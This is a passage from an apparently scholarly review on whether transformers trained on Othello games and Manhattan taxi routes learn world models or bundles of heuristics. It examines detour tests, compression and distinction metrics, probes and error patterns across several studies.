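*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those just after a pass. This result fits a heuristic that assumes alternating turns, which would nearly always work but fail after a pass, because passes are rare and the move list does not mark them. But a world model that was slow to update after a pass would make the same errors. Passes also tend to come late in the game, when the network is less reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and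 Ba, 2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A fair test would compare positions after a pass with other positions at the same move number and with the same number of legal moves.

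## Imperfect world models, mixtures and the error patterns that could separate them

Othello-GPT's extra errors after a player passes fit both the world-model and heuristic accounts. Many failures are similarly ambiguous, because a world model can be wrong in several ways, most of which matter more on unfamiliar inputs. The number of failures is therefore weak evidence for either account. It is more useful to know which errors a model makes and whether they recur when the same state comes up again.

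### Positions between the two accounts

A model with a partly wrong map still updates its internal state consistently. If a street-map model's map shows a one-way street as open in both directions, for example, the model will be prone to the same illegal turn on every trip that reaches that corner. Such errors are most likely where training data are sparse, so they become more common when a test sends the model to rarely visited corners. If the map is instead wrong about where a street leads, the model will have the wrong location after every trip along that street, but not after trips that reach the same corner another way.

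A model can also have an accurate map and still lose track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues found this error in the street-map network trained on random walks. The network represents each intersection as a direction in its activations, and the more than 4,500 directions overlap because they share a small part of the available space. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network may then propose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal weakens when the destination is far away or when the route is one the network would not have predicted. It drops sharply when a trip has already lasted 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary trips and 5.4% of those in a test with more distant destinations, so the shift made tracking errors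 more likely without changing the map.

A coarse state merges situations that allow the same next tokens. In the game with seven columns of 1,000 rows, a list of the full columns is enough to determine every legal move, and it has only 2⁷ = 128 possible values, against about 10²¹ possible boards. But the list can't be updated from the next move alone, because whether a disc fills a column depends on how many discs were already there. A model with a coarse state must recover the missing detail from the history or make errors later. The Manhattan network has a mild tendency to merge states this way, since it stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and it often recovers its position before making an illegal turn.

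Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it works only for some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will turn out to have local world models at most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) may have found an example. They used recordings of OpenAI's GPT-4o acting in text-based environments to train language models to predict the environment's reply to each action. With enough recordings, these simulators predicted more than 98% of replies exactly in a household environment and a science environment. The researchers then had various models choose actions inside the simulator, replayed those actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the model's usual success rate.

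For a science simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behavior, this ratio was 0.76 for GPT-4o but 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which often takes actions that the recordings do not cover. Training on the same number of recordings from four different models raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81. However, the broader training did not help every model, and GPT-4o-mini succeeds at only about 13% of the real tasks, so its ratios are based on few successes. New room layouts made little difference in the household environment. A local world model may therefore work in new places but fail after unfamiliar actions.

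A mixture uses a world model for part of the task and heuristics for the rest. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes one such mixture for problems like following cups through a series of swaps. The network first computes the arrangement's parity, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps leads to it. A fixed number of layers is enough for this, as in the odd-or-even task. A separate procedure then combines the swaps in stages to find the rest of the state. This procedure needs more layers for longer sequences, so it could fail while the parity was still correct.

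### What a failure is worth

A test result supports one account only if that account makes the result more probable than the other does. For a result E, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of a world model after E = odds before E × P(E | world model) / P(E | heuristics).

The likelihood ratio is P(E | world model) divided by P(E | heuristics), where E is the observed result. A single failure rules out a perfect world model, but trained networks rarely compute their task perfectly, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, so P(E | world model) has to average over imperfect world models too. Suppose this average gives a 60% chance of an illegal turn after a series of detours, and a heuristic bundle gives an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and someone who started at even odds should still give the world model a 43% chance. A success would have a ratio of 0.4/0.2 =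 2, which is stronger evidence for the world model than a failure is against it.

High scores can be just as uninformative. In the column game, which Vafa and colleagues call cumulative Connect-4, the uniform predictor gives every column a probability of 1/7 and makes only legal predictions in over 99% of states. A perfect world model does so in 100%, so the likelihood ratio for one correct prediction is about 1.007. If the test states were a random sample of all boards, a researcher would need about 330 correct predictions in a row to favor the world model by ten to one. No column can be full during the first 1,000 moves, so the ratio there is exactly 1, and testing more games doesn't change it.

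Longer continuations can separate the two. If one column holds 10 discs and another holds 500, then 501 more discs will fit in the first but not in the second. The uniform predictor misses this difference because it treats both columns alike. But most continuations would not reveal it. For one pair of boards in the paper by Vafa and colleagues, the shortest sequence that is legal from only one board has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards. Checking that a model gives the same output after two histories that reach the same board is also not enough, because the uniform predictor gives the same output after every history and so passes perfectly.

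Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe a case where perfect predictions on recordings of an expert would not show whether a network has learned how actions change the world. They study networks that receive a state and an action and predict the next state, usually after training on such recordings. Suppose the expert always takes action π(z) in state z, and the true next state after action a is T(z, a). A network could ignore the action it receives and output T(z, π(z)), the result of the expert's action. Its error on the expert's recordings would be zero, the same as for a network that had learned T.

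A better test combines a familiar state with a familiar action that the expert would not have taken there. If two actions lead to different results, a network that ignores the action must get at least one of them wrong. Nam and colleagues trained networks on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then tested them on new goals such as moving around the block without touching it. They also changed the action while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed less with the action where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behavior, which suggests that the networks relied partly on what the expert usually did.

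Some networks received the true state, so they could not fail by misreading an image. They still did much worse on new goals that required contact with objects, where their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. This suggests a problem with what they learned about how the state changes. A street-map model trained only on shortest paths has a similar gap in its training data.

### Reaching the same state twice

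A better way to tell the two accounts apart is to bring the model back to a state where it failed, but through a different history. Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases, and a researcher has a guess about which pattern in the history caused a particular error. The table shows how often the model should fail again. The 80% is an assumed figure, set below 100% because other rules in a bundle will sometimes override the faulty one.

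| Cause of the error | Second history contains the suspected pattern | Second history lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong map of that state | 100% | 100% |
| Random tracking slip | 10% | 10% |
| Heuristic triggered by the pattern | 80% | 10% |

If the error returns after a history without the pattern, that favors a wrong map over a heuristic by ten to one. If it doesn't return, a wrong map is ruled out, but a heuristic and a random slip remain equally likely, so the researcher also needs histories with the pattern to separate those two. In these histories, one repeated error favors the heuristic over a random slip by eight to one, and four repeated errors in five independent retests favor it by (0.8⁴ × 0.2)/(0.1⁴ × 0.9), or about 900 to one. Random slips are easy to simulate, as Vafa and colleagues did by corrupting correct street directions at their network's own error rate.

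The test is much weaker if slips depend on the history. Suppose a model slips half the time on the fifth of histories that are hardest to follow and never on the others. Its overall error rate is still 10%. After an error, it fails again half the time if the second history is also hard, and never if it is easy. This error pattern looks very much like a heuristic's. The Manhattan network's slips also depend on the history, because long trips, distant destinations and improbable routes all affect how well it tracks its position.

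One remedy is to choose second histories that are equally hard but contain different patterns. Errors caused by difficulty should then be as common as before, while errors caused by a particular pattern should become rarer. But it may be impossible to separate the two completely, since a route can be hard to follow because it contains unusual patterns.

The researcher should also check the model's output immediately after two histories reach the same state. Vafa and colleagues' compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two such histories. Beckmann and colleagues kept the histories fixed but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still decode the correct shared intersection after both histories in 99.8% of conditions. The network still represented the two histories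 as ending in the same place, and its errors came later, during the continuations.

### Four signatures

The repeated-error test is one of four ways to compare a model's errors with the two accounts.

| What to examine | Expected from an imperfect world model | Expected from a heuristic bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed by state or by history | A wrong map gives the same error by every route to a state | Errors follow patterns in the history |
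| Decline on longer or stranger inputs | Gradual, as slips accumulate | Abrupt or erratic, where rules run out |
| Type of wrong answer | Often correct about a coarser state | Resembles the answer to a familiar pattern |
| Internal state and output | The output fits the decoded state, even if that state is wrong | The output can be wrong although the decoded state is right |

An abrupt decline is less telling than it appears. If a model had the same small chance of slipping at every step, its accuracy would fall steadily with length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small errors in the attention mechanism build up and change the answer only when they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy at length c has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, the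 formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 1/2,000, accuracy is 99% at length 20, 71% at length 40 and 27% at length 80. If slips were independent and accuracy at length 40 were still 71%, accuracy would be 84% at length 20 and 51% at length 80. A model that follows the correct procedure throughout can therefore score almost perfectly on short inputs and then lose accuracy quickly as inputs get longer.

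Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the results well. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, accuracy collapsed on long answers even though the prompt contained an explicit algorithm. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different algorithms for different lengths, and its results fitted the formula once the prompt required a single algorithm. Erratic scores may be better evidence of separate rules than a sharp fall in accuracy. But the shape of a curve cannot establish its cause, and a version of the formula with different assumptions about how errors accumulate fitted about as well.

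The type of wrong answer can be strong evidence about what information a model has kept. Five cups have 120 arrangements, 60 of each parity, so a randomly chosen wrong arrangement has the correct parity in 59 of 119 cases. If ten wrong answers in a row all have the correct parity, the evidence favors a model that always gets the parity right over one whose wrong answers are random by about 1,100 to one. Both a coarse world model and a mixture that counts swaps with a shortcut would make these errors, so the errors don't show how the model computes the parity.

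Checking whether a network's output agrees with its internal state requires a probe, and the result can mislead. In the test with more distant destinations, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal in 24% of the Manhattan network's illegal moves. The network was using its map, but several intersections were partly active at once. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the weaker signals of the other intersections, the probability of illegal moves in these cases fell by 90%. The probe's top answer alone would wrongly suggest that the network had not used its map.

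### The equivalence objection

One objection is that the two accounts are not really rivals. If a bundle of heuristics contains enough rules to be right after every history, its outputs match those of a world model, and every test of its behavior has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two accounts. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the post by Lin and colleagues, extended this objection by arguing that a circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of layers consists of simple logical operations, none of which looks like an algorithm. Similarly, a short program that loops over an Othello board would become many separate local checks if a computer ran all the steps at once.

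The commenter suggested a criterion from circuit theory. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits. The family counts as an algorithm if a short program can generate all its members. If a short description could likewise generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, they might amount to a crisp algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

Finding many local rules in a model does not establish that it lacks an algorithm. Similarly, explaining a model's outputs with heuristics does not establish that the model uses them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes models' answers with weighted combinations of simple cues, but states that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism the models use.

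The two accounts still differ in how they extend to new cases. A person can write a short description that generates every line rule in Othello, but the network may have learned each rule from separate examples. If so, it will lack any rule it saw no examples of, whereas a network using a general procedure could derive that rule. A bundle of heuristics is equivalent to a world model only if it contains every rule, and distribution shift tests whether it is complete.

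A model that learns a general procedure may still learn the wrong one. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that y = |x| matches a repeating triangle wave everywhere between −1 and 1. Both are compact rules, but at x = 2 the first gives 2 and the wave gives 0. A failure outside the training range can therefore come from a compact rule that extends in an unintended way, not only from a bundle of heuristics.

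Networks with the same outputs can also respond differently to further training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks producing an identical image could have very different internal representations, depending on how they had learned it. Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand that capture the symmetry of |x|, so that changing a single weight alters the slope on both sides. They repeatedly retrained both these networks and conventionally trained ones on a different slope and then on the original, using only non-negative inputs. The hand-built networks preserved the function on negative inputs much better, although a large enough change in slope could still break the symmetry.

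These were small networks, and the ones with orderly representations came from hand design or from a system in which people selected images they liked. The experiments do not show what ordinary training produces in a sequence model, but they suggest a way to find out. A researcher could retrain Othello-GPT on a changed capture rule, using only moves on one side of the board, and check whether its predictions on the other side change too.

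## Detours on a street map

The detour test goes back to a dispute about rats. In the 1940s, stimulus-response psychologists held that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, each triggered by what it meets on the way. Edward Tolman thought rats learn where the food is. He and his colleagues trained rats to reach food along one path, then blocked that path and offered a "sunburst" of others. Rats that had learned only responses should have taken the paths most like the old one, but the rats in the experiment chose a path that pointed towards the food, according to the radio station WVAS (2013). Tolman later wrote of "cognitive maps". The evidence is more disputed than textbooks suggest. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, some researchers have since argued for dropping the idea that mammals form cognitive maps. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's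 Cognitive Maps*, rejects the common view that Tolman was abandoning behaviorism.

Vafa and colleagues gave transformers a similar test, using Manhattan's streets instead of a maze. They forced the models off their routes but never blocked a street, which limits what the results can show.

### The taxi study

Vafa and colleagues started with records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They kept only those within Manhattan and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street as two. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and no two streets leave an intersection in the same direction, so an origin and a list of directions determine a route. They made three training sets from this map and trained a separate transformer on each.

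| Training set | How the routes were made | Sequences | Tokens | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route from pickup to drop-off | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after adding random "traffic" to every street, in 50 versions | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random starting point | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

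The models then received origin-destination pairs that were not in their training sets. Depending on the model, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets to the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Compression and distinction

The Myhill-Nerode theorem suggests a stricter test than checking single turns. It implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of tokens is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the shortest sequences that are legal from the first but not the second.

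Suppose a driver can leave either of two corners, A and B, by going north or east. From A, the driver can go north and then east (NE), but not east twice (EE). From B, EE is possible but NE is not. Checking only the next turn can't tell the corners apart. Among routes of two blocks, the boundary of A against B is NE. Now suppose a model accepts both NE and EE after a history that ends at A, but neither after a history that ends at B. Vafa and colleagues would score it as follows:

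- **Distinction recall** is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. The model gets NE right, so its recall is 1.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the model's own boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second. The model's boundary contains NE and EE, and only NE qualifies, so its precision is ½.
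- **Compression precision** compares two histories that end at the same state, where the true boundary is empty. The score is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 if it does not.

A model accepts a sequence if it gives every token a probability above 0.01. There are too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues measured compression by sampling 30 complete continuations from the model after one of two histories and checking whether the model also accepted them after the other. If it rejected even one token, the score was 0.

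| Model | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. A very low error rate may explain these failures. If a continuation averages 50 turns, each pair of histories involves about 1,500 checks. A model that made independent errors on one token in 2,000 would pass with probability (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 47%. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one token after each pair of histories, the random-walk model scored 100%.

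The results also depend on the 1% threshold. If a legal turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, the model fails, although its two predictions are nearly the same. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk model's compression precision was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. At the lowest threshold, so many illegal turns pass that distinction recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That holds if coherence means matching the real map exactly, but at 0.01% the random-walk model comes fairly close, with scores of 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 on the three metrics.

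The threshold creates a different problem for the two shortest-path models, whose training rewards giving almost no probability to legal turns off the best route. Even a model that represented every street correctly would put many legal turns below the threshold. However, lowering the threshold to 0.0001% raised the shortest-path model's recall only to 0.29, so the model apparently doesn't reliably rank legal turns off the route above illegal ones. Its training did little to encourage that ranking.

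Vafa and colleagues also applied the metrics to Othello and to logic puzzles about seating.

### Forced turns and closed streets

For the detour test, Vafa and colleagues let each model generate a route one turn at a time and forced a detour at each step with a fixed probability. A random detour was any legal turn, and an adversarial detour was the legal turn the model considered least likely. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination within 100 steps. The table shows the share of trips that were valid. Judging by the standard errors, each figure is probably based on about 100 trips.

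| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
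| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Every street stayed open throughout the test. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) mistakenly describes the researchers as closing streets, and it quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of them cut accuracy to 67%. In the paper, 1% is the chance of a forced turn at each step.

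Closing a street would be a different test, because it would change which moves are allowed. Tolman's rats met the barrier themselves, but the prompt has no token for a closed street, so even a model with a perfect map of the old city would keep proposing that street. A fair test would have to tell the model about the closure or let it learn from refused turns.

The shortest-path models handle detours even worse than their completion rates suggest, because most test trips should have had no detour. The shortest-path model's trips average about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 0.99³⁹, or 68%, of them should have none. The model completed 69% of trips when detours were random and 66% when they were adversarial. The noisy shortest-path model makes longer trips, so about 60% should have had no detour. It completed 52% with random detours and 64% with adversarial ones.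 Both models seem to have failed on nearly every trip with even one detour.

### What the collapse rules out

A fixed error in the map can't explain this collapse. Suppose a detour leaves the taxi at intersection X, on its way to destination D. If the shortest-path model started a new trip from X to D, it would probably succeed, because about 75% of its routes were valid even when Vafa and colleagues picked both ends at random from the whole map. A fixed error should affect both trips equally, since they have the same intersection and destination, so the difference must come from the turns the taxi made before reaching X.

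This leaves two explanations. The model may have a usable map but lose its position after an unfamiliar turn, or it may rely on heuristics tied to patterns in the turns. Both predict that performance will collapse under detours, because the shortest-path training data contain no trips that leave the best route and then recover. The noisy data are more varied, but each trip is still the shortest route under some pattern of traffic. The detour scores therefore don't distinguish an imperfect world model from a bundle of heuristics.

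The random-walk model trained on wandering routes, so an occasional random detour is hardly a distribution shift for it, and its perfect score at a 10% detour rate is not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar histories. The score does show that the model has information about its position, because legal turns vary by intersection and, according to Beckmann and colleagues, even the most common set is correct at fewer than 10% of intersections.

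The variety of routes is a more likely cause of the random-walk model's advantage over the noisy shortest-path model than the amount of training. The two models are the same size, and the noisy model trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

Vafa and colleagues point out that the model with the best compression and distinction scores also handles detours best, and they take this as support for their metrics. But they compared only three models, and the random-walk model completed every trip at 10% detours despite failing half the compression tests.

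### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept every intersection in its true place and sampled 6,400 trips between random pairs. Their algorithm follows each trip turn by turn:

1. If a turn is legal on the real map, the algorithm adds the real street.
2. If the turn is illegal, it adds a false street in that direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection makes the longest run of later turns possible.
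3. If no street fits within the limits on length and on streets per intersection, it gives up on the trip.

The map reconstructed from the random-walk model contains flyovers and streets labelled northwest that run east. Vafa and colleagues varied the maximum street length between half a mile and a mile, and the maximum number of streets leaving an intersection between four and eight. The map was incoherent at every setting, and the reconstruction algorithm failed on between 1,323 and 1,987 trips.

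They also tested whether random errors could produce such a map. They took valid trips and changed one direction in about 20% of them, to match the model's share of invalid trips. The map drawn from these trips was much closer to the real one. This is good evidence against the explanation that the model tracks position correctly and only makes isolated errors.

The control does not rule out a model that loses track of its position and does not recover it. For example, a model at one corner might continue as if it were five blocks away. Its next few turns would be legal at the other corner, so the algorithm may draw a street between the two corners to make those turns possible. That street is a flyover, though the model's own map may not contain it. A model with a consistently wrong map would also produce flyovers. Retesting the model at the same corner, reached by a new route, could distinguish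 the two cases.

Two other features of the method make the maps look worse. First, it uses random pairs, which are harder than ordinary trips. Beckmann and colleagues found that the ends of a random pair are typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the random-walk training data. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by also sampling pairs as they had for training. More than 95% of the routes were then valid, but the maps still contained false streets. Second, the algorithm never removes a false street once it has added one, so even a low error rate will clutter a map if enough trips go into it, and those maps used 50,000.

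### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the random-walk network's activations instead of in its routes. They averaged the network's activations over visits to each intersection. From these averages, they recovered the exact set of legal turns at 99.4% of intersections. They also trained probes to predict where each legal turn leads, and the predictions were correct 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the probes' training.

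The network uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to shift the taxi's apparent position to another intersection one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

Other activations indicate the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed them, the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of the network's turns were still legal. Following streets and finding the way are therefore partly separate abilities. A valid trip requires both, so the detour score alone can't show which one failed.

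Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the hardest detour test, with adversarial detours at 75% of steps, on 10,000 trips. The network completed 63.6% of them, so the original figure of 51% was probably somewhat low. It made an illegal turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. A single forced turn weakened the network's tracking of position no more than one of its own turns did. The failures came from repeated detours, which kept the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. States with at least 40 turns taken and 20 still to go made up 32.3% of states in the detour test but only 0.4% of those in ordinary trips.

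Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn raised detour success from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69. This shows that losing the position causes some of the failures. But more than a quarter of the trips still failed, so either the edit did not fully restore the position or something else also went wrong.

The two shortest-path networks look very different inside:

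| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Correct next intersection predicted for a turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

These networks represent direction fairly well but the street map less precisely. This is closer to what the heuristic account predicts, since direction and some local knowledge of streets could be enough on familiar routes. Their performance collapses after one detour, and the cause may therefore differ from that of the random-walk network's failures after many detours, even though the same table reports both results.

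Evidence that a network lacks a map is weaker than evidence that it has one. Vafa and colleagues could read the shortest-path network's position with 91% accuracy on ordinary trips. Beckmann and colleagues did much better with a trained probe (92.3%) than with their averages (53.9%), although edits based on the probe changed the network's turns less reliably. The network may represent its position in a form that these edits don't capture. A shortest-path network also has little need to represent every legal turn, so failing to find the full set doesn't show that it fails to represent the streets it uses.

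### Later training and navigation studies

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new network on the shortest paths for 30 epochs (passes through the data). Its compression precision was 0.108 and it completed 69.2% of trips with 1% detours, almost the same as the original results. They also trained networks to predict several tokens ahead and to match their own later internal states. The best of these completed 73.3% of trips. About two-thirds of the trips contain no detour, so even this network recovered from few detours. Changing the training method helped much less than adding varied routes.

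In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 48 layers but only 88 million parameters on the random walks, for six epochs instead of one. They compared ordinary next-token training with three alternatives. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several future tokens at once. Joint multi-token prediction also gives it the tokens in between. Next-latent prediction trains it to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token, much like the update rule in a world model.

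| Training method | Compression precision | Valid trips with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next latent | 0.71 | 95% |

The joint multi-token network has half the compression precision of the next-token network but handles detours slightly better. Multi-token training raises detour success by ten percentage points without improving compression. These results weaken the claim that a model's compression score indicates how well it recovers from detours.

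The scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Teoh and colleagues used only pairs with a shortest path of at most 50 turns, to avoid penalising a network for poor long-range planning. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the same next-token network on the original, harder pairs, its compression precision was 0.523, compared with 0.524 for the original random-walk network. The apparent improvement therefore came mainly from the easier trips. With adversarial detours at 75%, the newer network still completed more trips than the original, 77.5% against 63.1%. Beckmann and colleagues also found that it lost its position about a third as often.

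Training a network to treat equivalent histories alike can also damage its map by adding false streets, even with ordinary training data. Zhong and colleagues demonstrate this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model that predicts one step ahead learns only the streets on these routes. If it must also predict two steps ahead, it strengthens a link from A to D, which neither route contains, because C and D both lead to E. In transformers trained on an artificial street network with 100 intersections, predicting four tokens ahead instead of one made the internal representations of histories that reach the same state more similar. It also raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut from 0.002% to 0.013%, which is still tiny.

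None of these studies removed a street from the Manhattan map. Beckmann and colleagues cite two studies that found representations of the maze inside maze-solving transformers, which suggests that internal maps are not unique to the taxi data. But a network can still take a wrong route when the whole map is available, because it plans poorly. Teoh and colleagues tested networks on star-shaped graphs, in which several separate paths lead out from a centre and only one reaches the goal. The prompt lists every connection, so the network doesn't have to remember the map. Networks trained to predict the next token still struggle, because every step after the first can be copied from the list of connections, and training gives them little practice at looking ahead to choose the first. Networks given next-latent training solved nearly all of these graphs.

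## Othello games unlike the training games

Othello has no destination, so a model's illegal move must come from how it handles the board, the turn or the rules. Researchers can make a game unusual just by choosing legal moves that don't appear in the training games.

### A missing opening

Li and colleagues generated 20 million random games but left out every game that began with C4 (in the official notation), one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the remaining games ranked an illegal move first 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all four openings.

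This confirms that Othello-GPT does not simply memorise whole games, and it is also evidence against rules tied to the exact first tokens. If only a quarter of the test games used the missing opening, always failing at White's first reply in those games would alone have raised the error rate to about 0.4%, so the network must get that reply right in at least 95% of them.

Both accounts predict that the network will cope with the missing opening, so its success hardly favors either. A local heuristic for trapping discs along one line works after any opening, and the training games still contained all the common lines of discs. Many boards from the training games can also recur in a test game from the third move onward, since C4 C3 D3 leads to the same board as D3 C3 C4.

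### Random games and championship games

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Each network was tested on new games of the kind it had trained on, so neither error rate measures distribution shift. The expert games aren't necessarily the cause of this error rate, because the two training sets also differ enormously in size.

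Yuan and Søgaard trained models on different amounts of each kind of game, which helps separate the two explanations. The table shows how often GPT-2's top predicted move was illegal in new games of the kind it was trained on.

| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 120,000 | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
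| Nearly 24 million | – | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games of each kind, all seven models made fewer illegal choices when trained on championship games. This makes sense because experts play only a few of the legal moves, so there is less to learn. The gap between the 5.17% and 0.01% error rates therefore probably comes mostly from the amount of data.

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 games of random legal moves to the network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. Its next move was legal 95% of the time on average, about the same as on championship games. It did worse between moves 10 and 30; after 15 random moves, for example, its next move was legal only 88% of the time.

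Rohekar and colleagues also used the network's last attention layer to infer which earlier moves influenced which later ones. The network was more likely to make a legal next move when this pattern of influence was clear. They take this as a sign that the network has a causal world model. However, the pattern could also be clearer in some games because they look more like the training games, and a bundle of heuristics would do better on those games too.

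### Merged histories and forced moves

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to both networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures.

The first set of scores is impressive, since the street-map network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 for compression. But the boards came from 1,000 simulated random games, and each board had to occur in at least two of them. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first several moves, so the test provides little evidence about different move sequences that lead to the same board late in the game.

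The championship network's scores are harder to interpret because the 1% threshold causes the same problem as it did for the shortest-path street-map networks. Experts almost never play some legal moves, so even a network that tracked the board perfectly should give many of those moves probabilities near or below 1%. This could lower its compression score and distinction recall. In random play, legal moves easily meet the threshold, because if there are ten, each should have a probability of about 10%.

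Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, as in the street-map test. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

| Forced moves | Training games | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Least likely | Championship | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
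| Least likely | Random | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The perfect scores in the 0% column may mean very little, because a network that always plays its top choice from the same starting position produces the same game every time.

The championship network gets most of its moves right even in games that look nothing like expert play, although Vafa and colleagues write that it "fails immediately". Their scores count whole games, and one illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. If the researcher forces half the moves in a 60-move game, the network chooses about 30 itself. An error rate of 14% per move would then leave 0.86³⁰, or about 1%, of games fully legal. When 10% of moves are forced at random, an error rate of just over 5% per move would explain the score. These error rates are close to those that Rohekar and colleagues measured on random games.

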